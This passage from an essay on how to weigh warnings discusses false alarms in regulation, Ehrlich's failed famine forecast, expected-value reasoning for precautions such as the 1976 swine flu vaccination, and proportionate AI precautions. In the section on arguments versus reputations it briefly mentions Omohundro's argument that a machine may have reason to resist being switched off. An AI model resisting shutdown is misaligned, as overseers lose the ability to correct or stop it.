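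In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the count for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is on the list of real risks, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

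Even if all 88 cases were classified perfectly, they would not give the false-alarm rate. Calculating it would require a list of imagined dangers, including those nobody warned about, and the cases come mostly from a few books attacking overregulation. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators avoid false alarms by demanding strong evidence before they act. If so, the low number of false alarms reflects that caution, and governments that acted on weaker evidence would make more mistakes.

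Paul Ehrlich made one of the most famous failed warnings in *The Population Bomb* (1968), where he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production grew faster than the population. Ehrlich can't say his warning prevented the disaster, because he had written that it would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He was a biologist who specialised in butterflies, and his forecast depended on farming and economics, so his expertise covered only part of the question.

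Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust his later forecasts of famine, but a much weaker reason to distrust a different scientist's warning about a different danger. An argument that cites Ehrlich against today's AI critics needs to show why those critics are more like him than like the chemists who warned about CFCs.

### The argument or the person?

One response to these difficulties is to ignore records and judge arguments. For example, whether a machine has reason to resist being switched off does not depend on who first said it does. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reading non-experts' predictions without knowing who wrote them. Where that is impossible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking that one's judgment of the prediction stays the same. Reputation can mislead. Burgman and McBride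 found that experts agreed on which colleagues were best, but that these rankings poorly predicted how well those colleagues answered questions.

The case for judging the person who gives a warning is that most people can't judge the argument for it. A clever writer can persuade readers of a false claim if they lack the technical knowledge to notice a missing step. Specialists don't settle these questions by debate either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Some evidence is also confidential, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust the people who have seen it.

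A critic's past record matters less when others can check more of the new warning. Readers can go through Omohundro's argument step by step, and researchers have tested parts of it on real models, so his reputation should hardly matter to anyone who has followed that work. No published calculation leads to Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, so readers can only ask how good his judgement is on such questions, and his record on medical jobs is very weak evidence of that. A reader who accepts Omohundro's argument and then becomes more certain because a famous scientist accepts it too is mistakenly counting the same evidence twice.

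### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

A warning with a 25% chance of being right may still deserve action. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the danger exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. Ford's vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth paying for when the probability of a pandemic was above about 2%, even without counting the 70,000 deaths. By this reasoning, the decision was defensible even though the epidemic never came.

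Supporters of precaution add that people often overlook the cost of doing nothing. The European Environment Agency noted in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are spread out and come later. Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can quickly correct an unnecessary rule, and that even a mistaken precaution can lead to useful inventions. The response to swine flu, for instance, left the United States with a national system for monitoring disease.

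But precautions can do harm too. About 40 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of reports linking it to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976, officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. Lawsuits roughly doubled the programme's cost. A false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Specialists also have a professional interest in making their subject sound urgent, which Tetlock and colleagues expected to make them somewhat less accurate.

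The agency's 2013 chapter *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists too attached to conventional ideas. That may be true of some opponents, but a judgement of the people does not answer their objection.

The calculation becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution, including precautions that contradict each other. In 1965 I. J. Good thought human survival required an ultraintelligent machine, but by 1998 he expected such a machine to cause extinction. Someone who followed him and looked only at the size of the loss would have had to hurry to build the machine in 1965 and stop work on it in 1998. The probability of the loss therefore still matters, and so does the chance that the precaution will work or make things worse.

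Some precautions are also more drastic than others. In 1976 one government adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. American regulators did better with nitrites, preservatives that can form cancer-causing chemicals but also protect cured meat from botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. They required manufacturers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance to block the harmful reaction. For AI, letting independent evaluators test a model before release has few drawbacks and could be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. A permanent ban on more capable models would have far greater drawbacks, including the loss of any medical advances the models might have produced, so it needs much stronger evidence.
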